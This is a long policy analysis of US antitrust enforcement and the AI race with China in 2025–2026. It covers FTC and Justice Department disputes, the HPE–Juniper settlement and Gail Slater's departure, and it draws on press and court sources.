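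This is close to Gail Slater's claim that competition at home helps America abroad, but Sacks was describing competition that already existed, while Slater wanted the government to protect it. The populists also doubt that the five competitors are as independent as they seem. FTC staff studied the partnerships that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the terms gave the larger companies significant revenue-sharing rights and some exclusivity, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. Ferguson and Holyoak thought the staff's predictions of harm from these deals were speculative, but they still wanted the FTC to make sure that "Big Tech incumbents do not control AI innovators".

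Sacks's main complaint about corporate power is that Anthropic seeks "regulatory capture", which means using government rules to keep rivals out. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was doing this through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The following March he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for models and chips, as quoted by the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America (2026). He fears that only rich companies could afford the approvals.

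Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August 2026 that the company tries to design proposals that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Generous enough exemptions would resolve the worry about startups, though a company that outgrew them would face the full cost. Sacks thinks the disagreement is deeper. He says Amodei believes that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize".

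In September 2026, the antitrust populists and those who put the AI race first ended up on the same side. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI business said they supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking the law against collusion, so Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. Trump and Sacks defended light regulation, and Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

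Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In this case the AI race was a reason to leave antitrust law unchanged, because the ban on collusion forces the companies to keep competing.

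### What the AI Action Plan tells the FTC to do

The White House put the race argument into official policy with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the introduction, which CNAS (2025) reproduces, the administration compares AI to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It says American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to stay ahead.

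To cut red tape, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) requires officials to review every FTC investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none relies on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". They must also review all the agency's final orders, consent decrees (settlements that bind a company as a court order would) and injunctions, whatever their date, and try to change or cancel any that impose such a burden.

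Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* notes that the White House never defined what counts as an undue burden. The government relations consultancy ML Strategies (2025) expected the review to undo consumer protection measures, while White & Case discussed it as antitrust policy. Both readings are possible because the FTC enforces both kinds of law and the instruction mentions neither.

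The wording does not cover the big monopoly suits. The instruction applies only to the FTC, and the Justice Department brought the cases against Google and Apple. The FTC's case against Meta dates from Trump's first term and was awaiting judgment when the plan appeared. Its case against Amazon began under Biden, but it was already a lawsuit in progress, not an investigation or a final order. If the White House had wanted to end these cases, it could have said so plainly. The FTC later appealed its loss to Meta and continued to prepare for trial against Amazon.

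The first order the FTC cancelled under the plan was much smaller, as Inside Privacy reported. Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, had offered a tool for generating customer reviews. In 2024 the Biden-era FTC accused it of giving people the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any such service. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, voted to set the settlement aside, with Rytr's consent.

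The commissioners explained their decision in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. A company can be liable for supplying a tool of deception if it writes the deceptive material itself, the tool is inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that a customer will use the tool to break the law. The commissioners found that the original complaint had alleged none of these. It showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one. Ferguson had made the same objection in 2024, when he voted against the settlement and warned that its logic would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

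The Action Plan therefore gave Ferguson an occasion to do what he already wanted to do. The decision's reasoning is also narrower than its opening talk of "global dominance" suggests. The commissioners concluded that Rytr had not broken the law and that the order against it therefore burdened innovation for no benefit. They did not excuse a real violation because of China, and the FTC said it would keep suing companies that use AI to deceive people. The decision would not help Google, which two courts have found to be an illegal monopolist, and Meador could vote for it without giving up any of his antitrust views.

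### Using China against the lawsuits

Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, has come closer than Sacks to arguing for antitrust restraint. At an antitrust event in March 2026, he said that enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI and that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He called it a "blessing" to have at least five leading AI developers overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

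Baasch was talking about the market for AI, so his view is compatible with suing Google over search or Apple over phones. It is harder to reconcile with Meador's belief that advantages compound quickly in digital markets. Baasch bases his case on how often the lead changes hands. That is a reasonable sign of competition today, but enforcers can learn little from it about who controls the chips, data centres and customers that developers will need later.

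Groups close to the technology industry argue that antitrust cases hinder American companies in competing with China, an argument Sacks has not made. In early 2025 NetChoice, a trade association that represents large internet companies, called for an end to "politically motivated lawsuits" against American technology firms. In *Lina Khan's FTC Played Right into China's Hands*, NetChoice argued that the cases against Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta took time and money away from that competition. It presented the cases as a progressive crusade, although two of them date from Trump's first term.

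NetChoice's most concrete example is Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, which Amazon dropped in January 2024. iRobot then cut 31 percent of its staff, and NetChoice said that Chinese manufacturers had gained most. Later events support this, since iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. But Amazon dropped the deal mainly because it saw no way to win approval from the European Union, and iRobot's fate is weak evidence about whether a suit over search defaults weakens American AI.

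In *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*, the think tank ITIF explains more fully how antitrust might help China. It credits large companies with the foundations of modern AI. Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and Amazon pioneered the cloud computing that lets startups train them. Big companies also finance the startups. ITIF argues that breaking up the big companies would scatter research just when China is catching up and encouraging its own firms to merge and grow.

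The populists can accept that history and still reject the conclusion. OpenAI, a startup, turned the transformer into a popular product before Google did, which suggests that an incumbent may invent something and be slow to sell it. The remedies the government sought also left Google's AI laboratories alone. The government first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies too, but dropped that demand in March 2025 because of the risk of unintended consequences for AI. That change addressed part of ITIF's concern without ending the case.

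ITIF also asks readers to imagine that President Eisenhower had responded to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, by breaking up the leading technology companies. His Justice Department had settled a monopoly suit against AT&T in 1956. The government dropped its demand that AT&T split off its manufacturing arm after the Defense Department argued that the company was vital to national security. But it still made AT&T license its patents, the remedy that Slater holds up as a model. ITIF can cite the settlement as evidence that security sometimes justifies keeping a company whole, although Slater can reply that the Cold War was no reason to drop the case.

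## Where the two sides clashed: mergers, lobbying and dismissals

Technology companies also made the AI race argument to the administration themselves, both publicly and in private meetings. Their lobbying is easier to document than its effect, because much of the reporting on the decisions relies on unnamed officials and lawyers who took part in the disputes.

### Google and Meta

In early March 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google had met Justice Department officials and urged them, on national security grounds, to stop trying to break up the company. Google largely confirmed the report, saying that it met regulators routinely and thought the government's proposals would harm the economy and national security. In April, as the hearing on search remedies opened, Google argued publicly that the proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

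On 7 March, within days of the reported meeting, the department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. No direct evidence links this change to the meeting, and there is a good alternative explanation. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, had told the court in February that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money, and the department said it had changed its position because of evidence from AI companies. It also kept asking for the sale of Chrome, the breakup that Google wanted it to abandon.

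Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied Trump directly to settle the FTC's case before its April 2025 trial, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and in January it had agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspended accounts. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg called Andrew Ferguson in late March and offered $450 million, when the FTC had been asking for $30 billion. Ferguson reportedly wanted at least $18 billion and a binding settlement order, and Meta raised its offer to nearly $1 billion, about what Facebook had paid for Instagram alone.

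The trial began on 14 April as planned. Meta complained publicly that the government was trying to break up an American company and that this would help China on AI. Ferguson had said he would obey a lawful order from Trump to drop the case, so the president could probably have stopped it, but he did not. If the Journal's account is right, Meta had access, money and an argument based on the AI race with China, but it still had to win in court.

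### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

National security arguments had more success in a merger case that had little to do with Big Tech. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies ranked second and third, behind Cisco, in the American market for wireless networks used by large organisations. Juniper's share of the North American market had grown from 1.7 percent in 2019 to 10.7 percent in 2024. The Antitrust Division sued to block the deal in January 2025, soon after Trump took office, and settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before trial.

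Most details of what happened in between come from states that intervened in the case and took sworn testimony. Judge Casey Pitts set out their account in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and noted that neither the government nor HPE seriously disputed it.

HPE hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had helped find candidates for Trump's Justice Department and thought he had probably recommended Gail Slater and several of the officials who later overruled her. Arthur Schwartz was a lobbyist with reported ties to Vice President JD Vance and the CIA director. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and outspoken critic of Big Tech, had been Slater's friend for at least eight years. He had welcomed the government's lawsuit when it was filed, writing "Amen" on X and adding, "3 into 2? You must sue."

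Slater's team was willing to settle. Biden's enforcers had largely abandoned negotiated merger settlements, and Slater had publicly committed to bringing them back, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026). But her staff wanted HPE to give up Juniper's whole wireless business. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's AI software for managing networks, and later to sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses that had about 0.1 percent of the market at issue. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan to spend more than $70 billion over five years. Slater objected to putting such promises in a merger settlement, according to her deputy Roger Alford, and the final version left them out.

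HPE also argued that the merger would help national security. On 21 May Schwartz and HPE's chief legal officer, John Schultz, met the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official. On 5 June Slater told the company that she did not believe in strengthening national security by creating national champions, a position she defended at Georgetown three months later. Schultz and Levi then went over her head and discussed national security, among other things, with Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff. Mizelle handed the talks to Stanley Woodward, now the associate attorney general, who agreed to terms close to those that Slater's team had rejected.

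The court record therefore shows what was argued and which officials heard it. It is less clear whether concern about China influenced the settlement. Axios reported in July 2025 that intelligence officials had pressed the department to settle, and quoted an unnamed national security official who called the deal critical to countering Huawei. The court's order does not mention Huawei or establish which of HPE's arguments persuaded Mizelle and Woodward. The department also had reason to settle because it might have lost the trial.

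The national security argument for the merger also has a weakness. The suit was about harm to American customers, and the United States already shuts Huawei out of most of its market. The merger could help against Huawei mainly by making HPE stronger abroad, while Americans would be left with one fewer supplier. In court, HPE's argument about competition was that the deal would help it challenge Cisco, an American company.

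### The firings and the judge's decision

In July 2025 the department fired Alford and William Rinner, the deputy in charge of merger enforcement, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he later learned the real reason was their objection to the settlement. In August he publicly accused Mizelle and Woodward of having "perverted justice" and said that political connections were deciding cases. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, relayed to the court Alford's hope that it would block the merger: "If you knew what I knew, you would hope so too." A department spokesman called Alford a self-promoter and compared him to James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017.

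Some of Alford's testimony is firsthand, since he attended some of the meetings he described. But his most dramatic claim, that Davis threatened to "destroy" Slater's job if she did not approve the settlement, is based on what Slater told him about a phone call.

The settlement needed a judge's approval under the Tunney Act of 1974, which Congress passed after suspicions that the Nixon administration had settled a merger case in return for political money. The act makes companies disclose their lobbying and requires the judge to decide whether a settlement is in the public interest. No court had used it to reject a merger settlement, according to The Capitol Forum's *HPE/Juniper*.

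Pitts approved the deal on 12 August 2026, although he found two breaches of the act. HPE had failed to disclose its contacts with national security officials, and the government had not listed the alternatives it considered. HPE argued that those meetings had not been about the settlement, but the law covers any contact "concerning or relevant to" it. Pitts decided that the breaches had caused no lasting harm because the states had brought the facts to light.

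On the merits, Pitts compared the settlement with what might happen if he refused it. Federal guidelines measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Under those guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. By the government's own figures, this deal added 343 and brought the total to 3,874. But the merged company's share would be about 27 percent, below the 30 percent at which the Supreme Court presumed a merger illegal in 1963, and the government could lose or drop its suit. Pitts concluded that weak remedies were better than none. He had little doubt that the merger might reduce competition, but he could not block it himself. The states can still bring their own case.

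Critics think this reasoning leaves the Tunney Act with little force. The government can always threaten to drop a case, and under Pitts's test almost any concession from a company looks better than that. Legal experts asked whether the act had become a dead letter, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). In The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, a law professor whose work Pitts had cited accused him of "blessing corruption." Pitts said the remedy for wrongdoing in the negotiations was separate legal or political action.

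### Why Slater lost her job

Slater announced her departure on X on 12 February 2026. She formally resigned, but the White House had asked her to, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster (Correct)* (2026). Attorney General Pam Bondi thanked her and gave no reason for the departure.

Officials hostile to Slater told Fox that she had not pursued Trump's "affordability" agenda hard enough. Their main example was an investigation into beef prices that they said had moved too slowly, according to Fox Business' *Inside Trump’s removal of DOJ antitrust chief Gail Slater*. Slater had said in November that her division was working hard to lower families' costs. The charge also seems inconsistent with her record on mergers, where she wanted tougher action against deals that could raise prices. Woodward, however, thinks quick settlements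 make things more affordable, according to a person familiar with his views who spoke to Bloomberg. If so, the complaint about affordability was partly a continuation of the dispute over settlements.

The same people described a breakdown of trust, saying Slater would not cooperate with the department's leaders and had travelled to Paris against their wishes. Bloomberg's sources said the department had approved the trip, to a meeting of competition officials, and then called her home partway through. In her last week she tried to replace her chief of staff, and Bondi overruled her. This dispute is better documented because Slater announced the aide's departure on X, in a post that later disappeared.

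Lobbying is the third explanation, and it again involves Davis. According to one unnamed person in Bloomberg's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026), Davis told Trump directly what he thought of Slater, which hastened her removal. The title was Davis's public comment on her departure. Bloomberg's sources said he had used the HPE settlement to win other clients, charging up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month and offering to go over Slater's head. Davis denied making that offer and called the story "fake news".

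One of those clients was Compass, a property company that wanted to merge with Anywhere Real Estate, its largest rival. Slater and her staff recommended an in-depth review, but senior officials let the deal close in January 2026. Another was Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, which was trying to settle a monopoly suit before its trial in March. Those talks were the latest source of friction when Slater left, according to Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026). Live Nation's shares rose by as much as 5.8 percent on the news. Investors apparently expected the department to become more lenient, though their reaction does not show why she left.

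These explanations are compatible. Slater resisted settlements that her superiors wanted, companies paid people to lobby those superiors, and the quarrels that followed made her look disloyal. She did not lose her job over Google, Apple or AI in any of the accounts. Davis's role is especially hard to explain as part of a contest between populists and the tech right, since he had backed her appointment and still criticises Big Tech. Vance, her former boss and the administration's best-known critic of monopoly, stayed out of the dispute.

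### Assefi, Woodward and Candeub

Omeed Assefi, one of Slater's deputies, became acting head of the Antitrust Division. In March he told a conservative audience that he was pursuing "the same vision that I think Gail set out", according to The Capitol Forum's *Antitrust Agenda* (2026). By then the department had settled its case against Live Nation, shortly after the trial began. More than 30 states continued the case, and in April a jury found that the company had broken antitrust law. Assefi said he was "very proud" of the settlement and called the states' verdict "great and historic". The verdict suggests that the government gave up a case it could have won, although the states still have to secure a remedy.

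Assefi was due to leave at the end of June. Woodward then took direct charge of the division without a formal announcement or a Senate vote, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that he later defended the arrangement by saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks career lawyers should have the last word, but it does not resolve the HPE dispute, because Trump had chosen Slater for the post and the Senate had confirmed her 78 to 19.

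People disagree about how unusual the interventions were. Bill Baer, who ran the division under Barack Obama, told Pitts's court that companies sometimes asked to see his superiors, who routinely refused. HPE replied that no rule stops senior officials from overruling the division. Bloomberg found that other antitrust chiefs had clashed with their bosses, but usually later in a case. Companies now go to the division's superiors from the start, as Netflix did in December 2025 when it wanted approval to buy Warner Bros.

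On 21 July 2026 Trump nominated Adam Candeub, who wrote Project 2025's chapter on the FTC, to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division. Candeub had been general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, since January 2025 (FCC, *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination*, 2026). A source told Godoy (*Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*, 2026) that Trump had discussed the job with Candeub in June at a meeting that included Ferguson.

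Candeub is a well-known critic of Big Tech, which would be surprising if the administration had removed Slater to protect the industry. Young (2026), in *Senate Big Tech Warriors, It's Time to Confirm Adam Candeub*, urged senators to confirm him because of his criticism. His confirmation could affect the cases against Google and Apple, according to Mallon (2026), in *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple*. At his hearing on 5 August, he promised enforcement in housing, healthcare and higher education as well, and said that consumer welfare depends on more than prices, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*.

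Left-wing opponents of monopoly judge Adam Candeub by his time at the communications regulator. The agency "rubber-stamped" every major merger in broadcasting, cable and wireless that came before it, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties' Statement on Adam Candeub's Nomination Hearing* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reported that Democratic senators questioned his independence. They had reason to, since Slater also arrived with strong populist credentials and her superiors still overruled her. The August hearing is the last clearly documented step in his nomination, and it is unclear whether the full Senate has voted on him.

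### How much the AI race explains

The lawsuits most relevant to AI changed less than the division's leadership did. The department continued its appeal for tougher remedies in the Google search case without Slater, and Woodward was in charge when it filed its main brief in July. If the administration had removed her to help Google, it could easily have narrowed the appeal or let it lapse.

The disputes that damaged Slater concerned office networks, estate agents and concert tickets. Lobbying appears to have affected mergers more than the monopoly suits, perhaps because a merger has a deadline and a settlement can end the dispute quickly. State governments are also co-plaintiffs in the Google cases, and courts had ruled against the company by 2025, so federal officials could not have ended those cases with a private settlement.

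National security can still influence antitrust policy more openly. In February 2026 the FTC and the Antitrust Division began a public inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Under Biden, the agencies had withdrawn the previous guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's objection. New guidelines could clarify which kinds of joint work by AI companies the agencies would not challenge, such as sharing information about security threats. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly already working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Asked about this in April, Assefi declined to discuss it directly but said he was open to "creative solutions" and wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He added that the division still had to stop unlawful collaboration.

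Such guidance would be much weaker than the antitrust exemption AI companies sought in September. It would describe how federal enforcers intend to apply the law, but it would not bind judges or stop states and private companies from suing. Rivals and customers can also comment on a draft before it takes effect, whereas the public learned about HPE's meetings at the CIA and the Pentagon only because the states went to court.
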